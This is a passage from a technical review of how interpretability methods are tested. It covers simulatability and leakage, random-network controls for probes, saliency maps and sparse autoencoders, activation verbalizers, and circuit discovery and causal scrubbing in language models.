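Only two of these 20 changes, LIME on census records and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The uncertainty is also large, roughly nine points either way for both, so the study can't rule out moderate benefits from the other methods. It does show that students couldn't tell which explanations helped. They rated the combination among the best, and their ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would get the next answer right.

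One failure shows the limited range of these explanations. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the rule from Anchors was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. The rule may well have been correct, but it didn't cover the edited sentence. LIME gave all five of its chosen words weights below 0.04 in size, against a baseline of 0.91, so its explanation gave no sign that these edits would flip the answer. With explanations, 7 of 13 responses were right.

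### Explanations that give away the answer

Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs apart from the test inputs because an explanation of the very answer readers have to predict may simply reveal that answer. From "The film is funny, so the review is positive", any reader could predict the model's answer perfectly without learning anything about the model.

This problem is called *leakage*, and it is common in explanations written in ordinary language. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a language model as the reader and counted an explanation as leaking if the model could predict the answer from the explanation alone. By that measure, about 85% of human explanations leaked for a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% for a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another.

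They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason often points to its conclusion, but they correct for it. They sort explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups. Within each group they calculate the gain, which is the reader's accuracy with question and explanation minus the accuracy with the question alone. The score is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

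Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those, the reader gets 60 answers right from the question alone and all 80 with the explanation, a gain of 25 points. On the other 20, the reader goes from 12 right to 10, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises 18 points, from 72% to 90%, but the adjusted score is only (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, the reader predicted answers with 92.3% accuracy from one model's explanations and 90.1% from human ones, but the adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for the humans. Crowd workers' ratings were no substitute for the adjusted score, since the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The adjustment is incomplete because, within the leaking group, the gain still includes whatever the reader got from seeing the answer. It is therefore safer to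 test on inputs other than the explained one.

But separate test inputs don't fully solve the problem when the reader is a language model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had recent language models predict the answers of text classifiers. Given a task description and the class names but no examples or explanations, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half of the test inputs were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct answer would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a reader must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Apparently the language models make many of the same mistakes as the classifiers, so they can predict those mistakes without learning anything about the classifiers.

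Explanations changed few of these predictions. They produced small gains for three of the four language models and a loss for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. In one comparison, the explanation for the class "dentist" gave either the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" or, as evidence against the class, the concept "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor". Average scores on the task were the same with either concept. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the reader's own judgement was less reliable.

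Poché and colleagues showed that an obvious remedy, hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 0", brings leakage back. They wrote dummy explanations that only linked each hidden label to its real name, for example Class 0 to "surgeon". The reader could then classify the texts itself, and the dummies outscored every genuine method even though they contained nothing about how the classifier works. The researchers recommend including such a dummy in every test with hidden names, and testing more on inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

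### A language model's own reasons

Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these explanations help people predict the model's answers to other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures how often such expectations match the model's actual answers, regardless of whether those answers are true.

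For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, ten for each yes-or-no question in their first dataset. Readers judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each related question. *Simulation precision* is the share of implied answers that match the model's answers. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implies an answer. An explanation that implies answers only to near-copies of the original question has low generality, even if its precision is perfect.

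On the yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that bacon sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but also that pork belly isn't hard to find there. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, GPT-4 reached 92% to 93%, although GPT-4 also took the reader's role in that task. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after answering made no clear difference, even though reasons written first can influence the answer.

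The readers did respond to what the explanations contained. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make them more predictive.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would predict with no explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered about three quarters of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so someone who knew the facts could have predicted many answers without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses this by having both human users and language models predict before and after seeing the explanations.

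*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made the comparison on newer models, for cases where a model had behaved unusually or made a mistake. Five language models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, predicted how a target model would respond to altered prompts. They saw the original conversation either alone or with the target's explanation. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't improve the predictions. After training intended to improve them, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models' confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour were often wrong.

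This doesn't contradict the earlier precision figures, because an explanation can agree with most of a model's later answers without helping a reader guess them any better. But it does mean that scaling up models hasn't by itself made their stated reasons predictive, at least for this sort of case.

Readers can't use an explanation to predict the exact wording of a longer answer, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to predictions about what the text will contain. For example, the explanation "the summary should include the key event" lets a reader predict that a summary of an article about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony.

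### Agreement between two halves of the data

If explanations of single answers keep turning out alike, they may reflect something general about the model. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, tested this with image classifiers. They used CLIP, a second model that represents images and text in the same space, to find directions in a classifier's activations for concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". They then erased concepts from the activations and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. Each explanation is a smallest set of concepts that either is enough to keep the answer or changes it when erased. This method changes the classifier's activations, which LIME and Anchors do not, but it still measures the effect on the output.

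The researchers collected images on which a classifier behaved in the same way, such as all the deer it recognized correctly, and split them at random into two halves. They listed up to five of the most frequent explanations for each half, then divided the number that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. If two lists of five share four explanations, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Explanations that differ by even one concept count as different, so long explanations tend to score lower.

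In most cases the top explanations were stable. This is very unlikely to happen by chance with thousands of possible explanations, so the lists don't just reflect the particular images used. For most behaviours, ten or fewer explanations also applied to every image in the set.

Explanations can agree across the two halves and still be wrong, because both halves come from the same dataset and go through the same procedure, so any systematic error affects both. For instance, one of the five most widely applicable explanations of why CLIP recognized ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. CLIP might really rely on something that resembles its direction for "sausage", or that direction might be a poor guide to the concept. Checking the explanation on a second half of the ship images can't show which is true.

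### Explanations of unfamiliar inputs

*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, tests predictors on questions from a different distribution than the questions that were explained, so a predictor can't just fill in answers from nearby examples.

Researchers can also generate a new explanation for each unfamiliar input, but it may be worse than the explanations for familiar ones. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognize animals in camera-trap photographs and tested them at locations missing from the training data. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. With ordinary training, the score for how faithfully the highlights reflected the network's predictions fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones. Two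 training methods designed to cope with new locations had smaller drops, but both scored lower than ordinary training at familiar locations, and one also scored lower at new ones, at 0.520.

Li and colleagues used a different explanation method and a score for scientific consistency on tabular land-use data. The score fell from 0.535 to −0.113.

Some highlights at new locations fell on tree branches instead of the animal, even when the network named the animal correctly. These highlights could be accurate explanations if the network really does use the branches. The lower faithfulness scores suggest that the explanations got worse, but they don't show whether the explanation of any single image is accurate. Li and colleagues responded by adding a training penalty for explanations that are inconsistent across locations, and the network's accuracy at new locations rose from 46% to 53%.

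## Would the method have found the same thing where there was nothing to find?

Testing an explanation on held-out inputs shows whether it applies beyond the inputs used to find it. An explanation that passes may still have nothing to do with what the network learned, because the same method might produce an equally good explanation of a network that has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from an experiment that exposed this problem in brain research. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 unrelated measurements will look significant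 by chance.

The salmon served as a *control*, a case where researchers know that what they are looking for is absent. Whatever the method finds there is background, and only results that exceed it count as evidence. To build a control for a neural network, researchers can randomize the labels, the network's weights or part of the method, or withhold the activations.

### Random labels for probes

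A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends both on what the activations contain and on what the probe itself has learned from the examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate the two. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

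For comparison, they trained the same probes on a *control task*. They assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adjective in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these pairings, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. The memorized tags still help on held-out sentences, since most of the words in them also appear in the training sentences.

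*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives all three in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (a weighted sum for each tag) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units can also memorize an arbitrary tag for almost every word. Its 97.3% on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The control measures how much a probe can memorize, which may be more than it memorized on the real task, so ELMo may contribute more than 4.5 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

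The larger probe also often mistagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, an error that was much rarer with the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe finds separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in the activations and combines them itself. If so, the distinction comes from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings (the initial list of numbers for each word). By accuracy alone, the second layer is barely better than the untrained network. But selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer, 26.0 for the first and 20.6 for the untrained network. Individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more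 on something else, presumably grammatical information that ELMo computed from context.

### No natural limit on a probe

It is still unclear how complex a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that if the activations preserve the whole sentence, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. But ELMo may hold some grammar in a form that a simple probe can't extract. When they tuned every probe for selectivity on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the best probe with hidden layers still beat the simplest, by 92.8% to 91.0%. No particular size marks the point where a probe stops extracting information and starts computing it, so anyone who claims that a network represents grammar has to specify the kind of probe that can find it.

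*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor imitation of the real task. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorization.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method, which uses a prompt to draw the property out of the language model, got 74.5% of the random tags right, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it one of the least selective probes, but other experiments in the same study suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that activations that identify each word clearly make any word-by-word table easier to learn, so the network contributes to control accuracy as well. (Another response is to score probes by description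 length, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) presents as a way to avoid tuning them for selectivity.)

Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The paper measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. On average, the real probes beat the shuffled controls by about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they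 had clearly picked up something besides position.

### Saliency maps of random networks

Another control keeps the method and the inputs but gives the network random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied it to *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's answer. If a map doesn't change with the weights, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Many maps use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are w₁ and w₂. With weights of 3 and −1, a gradient map shows that the first input matters more. With random weights of 0.2 and 0.9, it shows that the second does.

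The researchers randomized the networks' weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or one layer at a time, and the maps from some methods barely changed. Such maps can still look convincing, because a map that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph of a bird will highlight the bird whatever the weights are.

Later checks narrowed this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) examined eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomization. For one of these methods, the correlation between the maps before and after randomization fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

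The result also depends on the choice of images. If a photograph contains a single object, a correct map may look much like a tracing of its outlines. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore combined two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to classify only one of them, so that a good map had to highlight that object and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation, a method that modifies the gradients and had done badly in the original check, passed this one, with maps that looked clearly different from those of a random network. A similar map from a random network is thus a reason for suspicion, but it can also occur because a correct map of the test images would look much like an outline tracing.

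### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same test applies to labels for autoencoder features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For some copies, they drew each weight matrix at random with the same mean and variance as the trained one. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a scoring model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

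For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was clearer for small models. A further control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell to about chance, so the scoring procedure doesn't give every feature a high score.

The noise control suggests that the labels for random networks come from structure in the input. A random network still receives the same numbers each time "Tuesday" appears, and it passes on a consistent pattern. Heap and colleagues show this for a single layer. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists many properties that are mostly absent, and D gives each property a direction. A layer with random weights W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes only the directions of the properties, so an autoencoder can still find them. Networks also have non-linear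 steps, but in small experiments random networks preserved this sparse structure or even seemed to increase it.

On this view, the label "the word Tuesday" is true of a feature in a random network. The label describes structure in the text, which the network passes along without any training. Biderman and colleagues list separating structure in the data from a network's own computation as an open problem, and they add a third possible source of structure, the minds of the researchers.

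Trained networks have different features from random ones, but the scores don't show the difference. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained networks this spread grew from layer to layer, while features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. They also cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Unlike many concepts in language, useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to rare tokens.

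*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting values (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This version's labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On *RAVEL*, the benchmark that swaps features such as a city's continent between inputs, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

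"Close to random" is a loose constraint, though. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point. Autoencoders with completely frozen directions are a stricter control, and they did worse. In one comparison they accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations, against 85% with ordinary training, and on *RAVEL* they scored 0.57 to 0.62. So training the directions helps, but autoencoders can get much of a good score without it.

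Korznikov and colleagues also ran the opposite test, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present this result as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

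### Descriptions of activations

Some researchers skip features and have a language model, called a *verbalizer*, describe a target network's activations in words. But the activations encode the input text, and the verbalizer learned facts in its own training. If it reads activations from a sentence about Japan and outputs "yen", it may have recovered only the word "Japan" from the activations and produced "yen" from those facts.

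Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with an input-only baseline. They asked for facts such as a country's currency, and gave the verbalizer either the target model's activations or just the text the target had read. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, a verbalizer trained for the task averaged 64% from activations, and the same model without that training averaged 64% from text. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 61% from activations and 68% from text. Patchscopes, which needs no training, scored 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstruction matched the trained verbalizer on most of the questions, so the verbalizer's success on those questions doesn't require access to what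 the target knows.

In a stricter test, they taught the target model facts that the verbalizer couldn't know, about invented people with invented countries, foods and games. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. They then reversed the roles and taught the facts only to the verbalizer. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but the two methods gave the "right" answers 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but they certainly didn't come from the target.

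The zero scores may overstate the problem. In a related experiment with more invented people, a linear probe on the target's activations scored only 18% to 38%, so these facts seem hard to read by any method.

Newer verbalizers have passed a better-designed test. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one language model describes an activation and a second rebuilds the activation from the description. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied these verbalizers to three copies of each of four models. Each copy was fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without using it. The verbalizer was trained only on the original model, and all three copies were given the same text, which contained none of the words. The descriptions named the copy's secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The text and the verbalizer's own knowledge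 can't explain why the same prompt led to three different words.

This answers the input-only objection for at least one kind of hidden information. It doesn't contradict the zero scores of Li and colleagues, because a model that constantly hints at one word probably carries that word in far more of its activations than it would a single fact about one person.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) tries to prevent the problem during training. Its verbalizers learn to predict the tokens before or after those that supplied the activations, so they can't succeed by repeating their input. They could still recover the input and guess the surrounding text, as any language model can. Recovering secrets that exist only in a model's weights is better evidence, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that such oracles have also recovered some of these. But when it compared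 an oracle with a natural language autoencoder on the same activations, their answers shared only a minority of concepts.

A verbalizer can therefore convey something real about the target and still be wrong in much of what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction proves only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, which it can do without explaining anything. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details. A different training signal kept the gains and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

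A concept's absence from a description is also weak evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), six secret words, including "snow" and "jump", appeared more reliably when the verbalizer read an early layer than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these controls belong to ordinary statistics. An explanation is an estimate from a finite sample, so a different sample or random seed would have given a somewhat different explanation. The low overlap between autoencoders that differ only in their seeds shows how large this variation can be. Researchers should therefore report the spread of their explanations and test each one against a *null hypothesis*, a specific account of how the result could arise without the proposed mechanism.

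To test against random networks, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized copies, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none matches, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

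The paper applies this test to probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers. The probes did far better than guessing on every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies of BERT on any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only on the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers.

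A third experiment shows how the choice of null changes what is being tested. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produce in Pythia 160M. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes after the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the last layer the difference was about 25 times the random variation between copies. The model learns some geography in its layers, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Using shuffled labels or a partly trained copy as the null would test something different again, so a researcher has to say which null the explanation outperformed.

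Some researchers would rather judge explanations by their usefulness. The paper is sympathetic to this view but points out that a usefulness score also needs a control. It cautions that beating a random network is a weak test, because researchers have found algorithms that align with random networks, and several incompatible explanations can all outperform the random baseline.

In a minimal example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that the answer travels through A, another is that it travels through B, and a third is that it travels through both. If we keep only A and set B to 0, the output still equals X, and the same is true if we keep only B. All three explanations predict every output correctly, and preferring the simplest leaves a tie between A and B. We can separate them by intervening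 on the units. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves the one that uses both. Finding such interventions is much harder in a larger network, because researchers don't know in advance where the redundant paths are.

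## Do circuits found on one set of prompts hold on others?

A circuit is the part of a network that produces one behaviour. Researchers find it by intervening on the network while it processes a discovery set of prompts, often hundreds of sentences built from a few templates. A circuit that only worked on those templates would be of little use for monitoring or removing the behaviour, because users phrase things differently.

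### From prompts to a circuit

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer has several *attention heads*, which move information between token positions, and a block of ordinary neurons. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) explains that these components all read from a shared list of numbers at each position and write their results back to it. We can therefore draw the network as a graph, with an edge wherever one component reads what an earlier one wrote. A circuit is a part of this graph.

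The best-studied example is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not with "John", the subject. To find the circuit for a task like this, researchers typically do the following:

1. They write many such prompts and pair each one with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, for instance one with other names.
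2. They choose a metric. The network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the usual metric is the *logit difference*, here the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". A difference of 2 makes "Mary" e², or about 7, times as likely as "John".
3. They run the network on the original prompt, replace the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measure how far the metric moves. They repeat this for the other edges.
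4. They keep the edges that matter most, replace the signals on all the others at once, and check that the output survives.

The third step is slow because an 8-billion-weight model has about a million edges. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, goes through the edges one by one and deletes each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each signal by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the metric is to that signal. If the corrupted prompt changes a signal by 0.5 and the metric moves by 4 per unit, the estimated effect is 2. This assumes the metric changes linearly with the signal, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted prompts.

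Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give a common formula for a circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m(G) is the metric for the full network, m(C) is the metric when only the circuit C keeps its original signals, and m(∅) is the metric when no part of the network keeps them. If these are 3.5, 3.1 and −0.5, the faithfulness is 3.6/4.0, or 0.9. Researchers generally keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges whose faithfulness reaches about 0.8 on held-out prompts. The score compares only outputs, and the held-out prompts usually come from the same templates as the prompts used to find the circuit.

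### The IOI circuit with a second Mary

Wang and colleagues (2023) found a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-weight model from 2019, for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They described the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this to reduce the attention that a last group, the name movers, gives to "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

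*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this account with prompts on which the algorithm should fail. The first variant adds "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, so both names occur twice and removing repeated names leaves none. In the second, Mary appears three times, so an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John". The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind.

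| Prompts | Full network | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The network still prefers "Mary" on the new prompts, but less strongly, while the original circuit's preference hardly weakens. The circuit's logit difference divided by the network's is 0.90 on the original prompts, 1.29 with two Marys and 2.59 with three. A faithful circuit would have a ratio close to 1, so 2.59 means that the circuit no longer behaves like the network.

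The method used to isolate the circuit helped it answer correctly. The researchers replaced every signal outside the circuit with an average. This included the signals from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeated names, because the original prompts had no second "Mary" and the circuit therefore had no edges for one. Those heads could then detect only the repeated "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full network, one of the heads that suppress names divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the same head gives "John" more than twice as much attention. Tests on the original prompts could not have revealed this, because only one name repeats in them.

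Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt. Both new circuits reused all 26 components and all 110 edges of the original, and added only 10 edges for each extra "Mary". They reached 77% and 79% of the network's logit difference. The components thus carried over to the new prompts much better than the algorithm did. The three-step algorithm also doesn't cover the order of the names, although one head attends mainly to whichever name comes first and the network does better when that name is "Mary".

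### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score doesn't depend on what researchers say the components compute, so they could describe every head in the IOI circuit wrongly and still get 0.90. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a way to test those descriptions.

The researcher first writes down a hypothesis that pairs components of the network with properties of the input. The researcher then replaces each component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input that has the same value of the property paired with that component. Components that the hypothesis leaves out receive activations from any input. The procedure works backward from the output to the input, so a single output can combine activations from many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not harm the network's performance.

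Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and nothing else matters. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the test may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It may replace B's activation with one from any input whose second number is greater than 3. If the network relies on A to distinguish 5 from 8, its answers will get worse.

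Redwood Research tested a hypothesis about how a small transformer decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It held that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open parentheses as closed ones, while a third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The researchers scored the hypothesis by the network's loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right answer). They set 100% at the original network's loss of 0.0003 and 0% at 4.30, the loss with shuffled labels. The score was 88% when they specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they did so for only the third head, and 72% when they did so for all three.

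That 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a lower loss, 0.57. But the scrubbed network still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high because it stayed very confident when it was wrong. In a comment some months later, one of the authors admitted being confused about what these percentages mean. According to another comment, the project's negative results led the team to give up interpretability research.

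The score also depends on how specific the hypothesis is. The hypothesis that the network as a whole computes whether the string is balanced allows no replacements inside the network, so nothing changes and the score is 100%. A memorizing explanation, in which every component represents the exact input, also scores 100%, because only the original input matches and each replacement puts back what was already there. Circuits have the same problem, since the full network is a perfectly faithful circuit. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that leave similar amounts of the network in place. The 72% hypothesis was specific enough to combine activations from up to 51 different strings in one answer, which explains part of its lower score.

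A false hypothesis can also score well if the property it names usually occurs with the real one. Without the condition that the string starts with an open parenthesis, a simpler version of the hypothesis scored 88% instead of 93%. Nobody could have told from the 88% alone that something was missing. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't separate them, and a similar problem arises in choosing between the labels "French" and "parliament" for an autoencoder feature.

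The method was more useful for improving a hypothesis step by step. Redwood Research studied *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The standard account of these heads recovered 35% of a two-layer model's performance. The researchers then revised the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added more paths. The revised account recovered 86%.

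### Counting mechanisms

Circuit discovery averages the importance of each edge over all prompts and returns a single circuit. If the network handled half of the prompts one way and half another, the circuit would not show the difference.

Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit can merge two mechanisms without this being detectable from its faithfulness score. They deliberately mixed addition with *entity binding*, such as reading that the key is in box D and later completing "Box D contains the". In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit had 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The network therefore seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. But a single circuit found on a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both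 of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

A circuit can also fail to transfer between prompts within what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, or with single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, counting a drop in faithfulness as a failure only if it exceeded the noise. Out of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the faithfulness of a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth.

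The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, the model may handle the harder variant with everything it uses for the easier one plus something more, as GPT-2 did with the second "Mary".

The opposite mistake is to see two mechanisms where there is one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They ran ACDC separately on prompts made of rare, medium and common words, repeated each search with new words, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed, and those for rarer words were consistently larger, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

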